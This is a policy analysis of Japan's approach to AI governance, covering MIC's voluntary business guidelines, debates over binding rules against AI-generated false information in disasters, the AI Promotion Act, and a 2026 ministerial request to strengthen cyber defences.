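In October 2024 MIC surveyed 80 companies, of which 79% knew of the guidelines and 40% had used them. Only 9% had used the checklist or worksheets. A year later, 81% of the 112 companies that responded knew of the guidelines and 46% had used them. The most common uses were writing or updating internal rules, sharing the guidelines within the organisation and identifying the most important risks.

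These figures almost certainly overstate use among Japanese businesses. For the 2024 survey, MIC picked three trade associations that it already had ties with and that had relatively many members involved in AI, according to 総務省's *「AI事業者ガイドラインの普及・浸透及びAIガバナンスの取組状況等に関する実態把握調査」集計結果* (2024). In 2025 it added two more, including the AI Governance Association, whose members presumably care more than most about AI governance. That change, or chance in such small samples, could explain the rise from 40% to 46%. Companies that have "used" the guidelines may also have only circulated them.

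Companies complained to MIC that the text was too abstract to apply to particular cases, offered little to small firms and was hard to read. One respondent had tried and given up. A council member had warned in September 2023 that faithfully preserving the old guidelines would produce a long, repetitive patchwork.

One business user complained that far too many of the pages were irrelevant and suggested separate guidelines for developers, providers and users. Matsumoto had wanted each group to get the information it needed, and Takaichi had wanted a single document. The ministries tried to do both with separate chapters, but that didn't work for at least this user. The chatbot and the beginners' manual are attempts to fix the problem without splitting the guidelines up again.

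## Where he considered law: false information online and the case against voluntary rules

The AI Guidelines for Business do not cover private individuals, so they don't apply to someone who makes a fake video at home and posts it online. Matsumoto came closest to supporting binding rules for AI when discussing false information of this kind.

### His statement of 22 May 2024

Matsumoto told the AI Strategy Council that Japan had to consider its institutional framework (制度) for AI from two sides, expanding opportunities and restraining risks. MIC was working on the spread of false and mistaken information made with generative AI. It was studying comprehensive measures, including institutional ones, while weighing them against freedom of expression, and meant to reach conclusions that summer, according to the council's minutes.

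The word 制度 means a formal system or set of institutions, usually but not necessarily one based in law. The Cabinet Office presented a paper on AI 制度 at the same meeting, and the study group that later prepared Japan's AI law had the word in its name. So Matsumoto was very probably telling the council that MIC might propose legislation. He did not say that it would, or what a law would require.

This shows that he did not oppose binding rules as such. A year earlier he had named appropriate regulation as one of his three aims, and in March 2024 his ministry had sent the Diet a bill imposing new duties on online platforms. But in his remarks to the council he never proposed a binding rule for AI developers or argued that soft law was better in principle. Some of the council's experts made that argument. The minutes contain only his short prepared remarks, and his answers to questions in the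 Diet may show more of his own view.

He also didn't explain how he would balance these measures against free expression. If the state punishes false posts, an official has to decide which posts are false. In a disaster, a resident who reports in good faith that a road is under water may turn out to be wrong, and the law shouldn't frighten such people into silence. People and companies can also spread falsehoods unintentionally when they use generative AI. MIC's 2024 white paper noted that the technology produces plausible falsehoods and that technical measures cannot entirely prevent them (総務省). A law against false content in general would catch many people and companies who meant no harm.

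The ministry roughly kept to his timetable. Its expert panel on online information discussed a draft report on 27 June, with newspapers, broadcasters, fact-checkers and the police among the observers, according to minutes from 総務省.

### The platform law

The March 2024 bill amended a law that limits internet providers' liability for users' posts and governs when providers must reveal who posted them. The amended law is known as the Information Distribution Platform Act (情報流通プラットフォーム対処法).

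The bill grew out of complaints about defamation and other illegal or harmful posts. According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省), victims who wanted a post taken down had trouble finding where to apply, and the post spread because platforms were slow to respond. Platforms often didn't tell victims whether they had acted, and their policies were too abstract to show what they would remove. In January 2024 the ministry's experts concluded that legislation was needed to make large platforms handle removals faster and be more open about how they do it. The lower house amended the bill, and the Diet passed it in May.

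The duties fall only on large providers that the MIC minister designates, according to the law firm Mori Hamada & Matsumoto. This is hard law, but fairly mild. It deals mainly with how a platform handles complaints and how clearly it states its own rules, so officials do not have to judge each post. That fits Matsumoto's concern for free expression, although it isn't clear how much he shaped the law. He had been back at the ministry for only a few weeks when the experts finished their work.

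The law puts no duties on AI developers, and it does not require a platform to remove a post merely because it is false. MIC evidently didn't consider the problem of AI-made falsehoods solved, since Matsumoto said that same month that it was still under study.

### A fake video in a flood

On 11 May 2023, a council member recalled that fake AI-generated images had spread on social media during the 2022 floods in Shizuoka (AI戦略会議). That June, Takaichi told the council that fake videos in a disaster could delay evacuation or rescue and lead to deaths.

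Suppose that during a typhoon someone posts an AI-made video of a bridge collapsing on an evacuation route. Some residents believe it and stay home.

The platform law would do little here. The video is about a bridge and defames no one, so there is no obvious victim to request its removal. If it instead showed the real mayor telling people to stay indoors, the mayor could make a request, but the floodwater might arrive before the platform responded.

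Voluntary measures could help somewhat more. A company that follows the Hiroshima code may have built a watermark into its video generator, and the platform may detect the watermark and label the video. But a person posting a video can choose a generator without a watermark. On 26 May 2023 a council member raised further doubts about requiring people to label AI content. The member said that fakes are hard to detect, that the requirement might drive their makers underground, and that AI material would eventually mix with everything else until nobody could trace it (AI戦略会議).

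Labels also work better on some viewers than on others. According to slides published by 宮城県 (Miyagi Prefecture), which cite a 2025 study by Shibuya, Nakazato and Takagi, a warning that AI made a video has some effect, but people rely more on what they already believe. A resident who has always thought the bridge unsafe may ignore the label.

The same slides describe what happened after the Noto Peninsula earthquake of 2024, the first large disaster in Japan after the social network X began paying users. Many false, exaggerated or copied posts seemed intended to attract views. About 85% of the copied posts came from accounts that the researchers judged not to belong to Japanese speakers. If most of those people were abroad, which seems likely, a Japanese law against making fakes would have had little effect on them. But they all needed the platform, and many apparently wanted its money. Requiring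 platforms to withhold payment for disaster posts until someone has checked them would therefore reduce the incentive to post fakes, and it would restrict speech less than removal because the posts could stay up. Platforms could adopt such a rule voluntarily. It would not deter someone who just wants to cause a panic.

A quick official correction might do the most good, and it needs no restriction on speech. Takaichi said in May 2023 that she had heard of a system in Taiwan in which the government, private groups and experts corrected fake news within two hours. She had said that Japan already had arrangements for informing people abroad, and in June she called for it to be able to correct falsehoods quickly for its own public (AI戦略会議). Corrections only work if residents see them and trust the source.

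One member of the council had suggested treating disasters and elections as special cases, while urging caution. After a disaster, a city engineer can check in minutes whether a bridge is standing, and the city has no obvious reason to lie about it. In an election, however, the officials who would decide what is false may answer to one of the candidates. A narrow duty on large platforms to act at once on a disaster agency's notice about a physical fact would be easier to defend than a general law on false information. Neither the 2024 amendment nor the business guidelines impose such a duty, so Matsumoto had good reason to keep legal measures under consideration.

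### What the experts disagreed about

The council's experts had been arguing about law since their first meeting. One said that Japan should respond to the risks through soft law as far as possible, in coordination with other countries. Japan should start with the technical standards its specialists were already helping to write in international bodies, use existing law where that was enough, and carefully identify what existing law could not handle. Another expert warned on 26 May 2023 that strong regulation would hinder legitimate activity and still fail to stop misuse, which would continue where it was harder to see.

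That warning is persuasive about people who make fakes, because open models, which anyone can download and run privately, were already multiplying in May 2023, as another member had pointed out. It is much less persuasive about large platforms, which can't go underground without losing their users. The argument is about whom to regulate, and it gives little support to voluntary rules for companies that operate openly.

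The expert who had argued that a reasonable hard law can make business more predictable said at both meetings that the choice between hard and soft law was unproductive. The expert considered it just as wrong to think that a law solves everything. The minutes of the first meeting also record a complaint that Japan's legal drafters try to define every element of an offence in detail, so as technology changes, harmful conduct escapes the law while pointless restrictions survive. The suggested remedy was to legislate more by principle and leave businesses to judge the risks themselves.

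Businesses get certainty mostly from detailed rules, so a law based on general principles gives them less of it. If the law tells a business only to take appropriate care, the business may know little more about what it can safely do than it did under a guideline. Principles are still a reasonable choice for a technology that changes every few months, but their supporters can't also claim the full benefit of predictability.

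The expert's best example was Japan's existing act on the transparency of digital platforms, which requires a limited group of businesses to disclose the main factors behind their rankings. The expert called this co-regulation, and doubted that a similar list of factors would tell people much about an AI system. The 2024 platform amendment has a similar design. It imposes legal duties of openness on a few designated companies but lets them write their own rules, so in practice Matsumoto's ministry was already mixing hard and soft law.

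At the first meeting, a member reported that a few people at a recent World Economic Forum conference on generative AI wanted to go much further and had called for something like the approval of medicines, with proof of safety before release. It isn't clear that this would prevent the bridge video, since a generator good enough for film-makers can also fake a flood.

By May 2024 the government had settled on a mixed approach. According to one council member's summary, the Cabinet Office's paper on AI 制度 (institutional framework) would make the fullest use of soft law while considering necessary legal regulation for high-risk AI. The members who commented supported this. Agreement was easy at this stage because, as the same member acknowledged, it was still undecided what counted as high risk and which legal rules would suit it. Another member said the state should not leave companies to do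 business in a legal grey area.

A high-risk category would also be a poor fit for false information. A video generator is harmless nearly all the time, but one clip posted at the wrong moment can be dangerous. A law that sorts AI systems by risk will either leave the generator out of the high-risk category or burden everyone who uses it for harmless purposes. Matsumoto's ministry was addressing the problem through how information circulates online, which seems the better place to start.

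### The AI Promotion Act

A study group on AI legislation first met on 2 August 2024, in a joint session with the council, while Matsumoto was still minister. Its members included lawyers, a consumer adviser and people from Fujitsu and NEC, according to 内閣府's *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回） 合同会議 議事要旨* (2024). The experts produced an interim report in February 2025, and the Diet passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May. Matsumoto had left the cabinet almost eight months earlier, so it would be wrong to attribute the Act to him.

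The Cabinet Office's January 2025 explanation of the draft lists duties for the state, local governments, research bodies, businesses that use AI, and citizens. Businesses must cooperate with the government's AI measures, and the government must set up an AI Strategy Headquarters, adopt a basic plan, prepare guidelines and gather information. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba explained on 2 June 2025 that if AI harms people's rights or interests, the state can investigate and then give the businesses concerned guidance or advice, according to 内閣府's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025). The Act carries no penalties and has no separate binding rules for high-risk AI.

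Ishiba mentioned the spread of false information as one of the risks behind this power. In the bridge case, officials could ask the company behind the generator how someone had made the video and advise it to improve its safeguards. They would be doing this after the flood, and they could not fine the company under the Act.

A member of the council argued at that meeting that the lack of penalties could be a strength. The member said that authorities with severe powers often hesitate to use them when it is unclear whether anyone has broken the law. Without penalties, officials and companies alike could raise problems early and look into them without fear. The member was referring to questions that fall between several laws or that people have so far left to private lawsuits.

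This argument has some merit. An official who only wants to learn how a product works may well get a franker answer than a prosecutor would. But that depends on the company's willingness to cooperate, and the companies with the most to hide will be the least willing. The argument also concerns a law whose only tool is a heavy penalty. Officials would be much less hesitant to impose a small fine for refusing to answer questions, and companies could still choose whether to follow the advice.

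MIC wanted to connect these investigations to the Hiroshima process. Hideto Kawasaki, a parliamentary vice-minister there, told the June meeting in writing that the state should use the reports companies file under the OECD framework, to keep its inquiries consistent with other countries' and reduce the burden on business. This would give the reports a use in Japanese law, the sort of practical link that Matsumoto's idea of interoperability had lacked. Officials would still have to check the reports' accuracy, since the OECD does not.

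In a resolution attached to the bill, the upper house called for research on alignment, which means making AI act in line with human ethics, values and purposes, and for clear warnings to businesses and the public about risks. It also told the government to give full weight to the benefits of adopting AI, not only to minimise risks. This is close to Matsumoto's formula of opportunities and risks, and offers as little guidance on what to do when the two conflict.

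The government has put much of its effort under the Act into promoting AI. By November 2025, a new expert panel that included many of the council's old members was meeting with the AI strategy minister, Kimi Onoda. At the headquarters' meeting on 19 December, Takaichi, by then prime minister, gave seven instructions. The first was to make thorough use of Gennai, the government's own AI system, and to open it to more than 100,000 officials from May 2026. The cabinet adopted the basic plan four days later. The plan commits the government to using AI itself before asking others to, and to encouraging senior officials to set an example, according to a Cabinet Office document.

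### Working by request in May 2026

Japan then faced a more urgent risk than most of those the council had discussed. Claude Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic, is very good at finding weaknesses in computer systems, which makes it useful to attackers as well as defenders. On 18 May 2026 the government drew up a package of measures that included stronger defences for 15 key infrastructure sectors. Three days later MIC called in representatives of telecom companies, broadcasters, Japan Post and the prefectural governors. The minister, Yoshimasa Hayashi, asked them to do more to prevent service disruptions and information leaks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Raises Concerns over Advanced AI, Urges Measures*.

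A meeting like this is the quickest form of soft law. A minister can hold one within days, whereas the AI Promotion Act took about ten months from the study group's first session to the final vote. The attendees were also unusually likely to listen. They run services whose failures everyone notices, and an attack would hurt them too. MIC also already oversees telecommunications, broadcasting and the post, so its requests carry some weight even without a penalty.

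So if the request works, that will be weak evidence for voluntary rules in general. The person who posts the bridge video has no such relationship with the ministry and loses nothing by ignoring its requests. Smaller local governments may agree with Hayashi but still lack the staff to fix their systems quickly. They need money and engineers more than a guideline or a law.

Hayashi's request was also directed at potential victims of cyberattacks. It could make Japanese networks harder to break into, but it placed no condition on who could use Claude Mythos or how Anthropic released it. Better defences are worth having under any legal system, because attackers can use models from countries where Japanese law has little effect, but Japan still needs to decide what to require of the developers it can reach.
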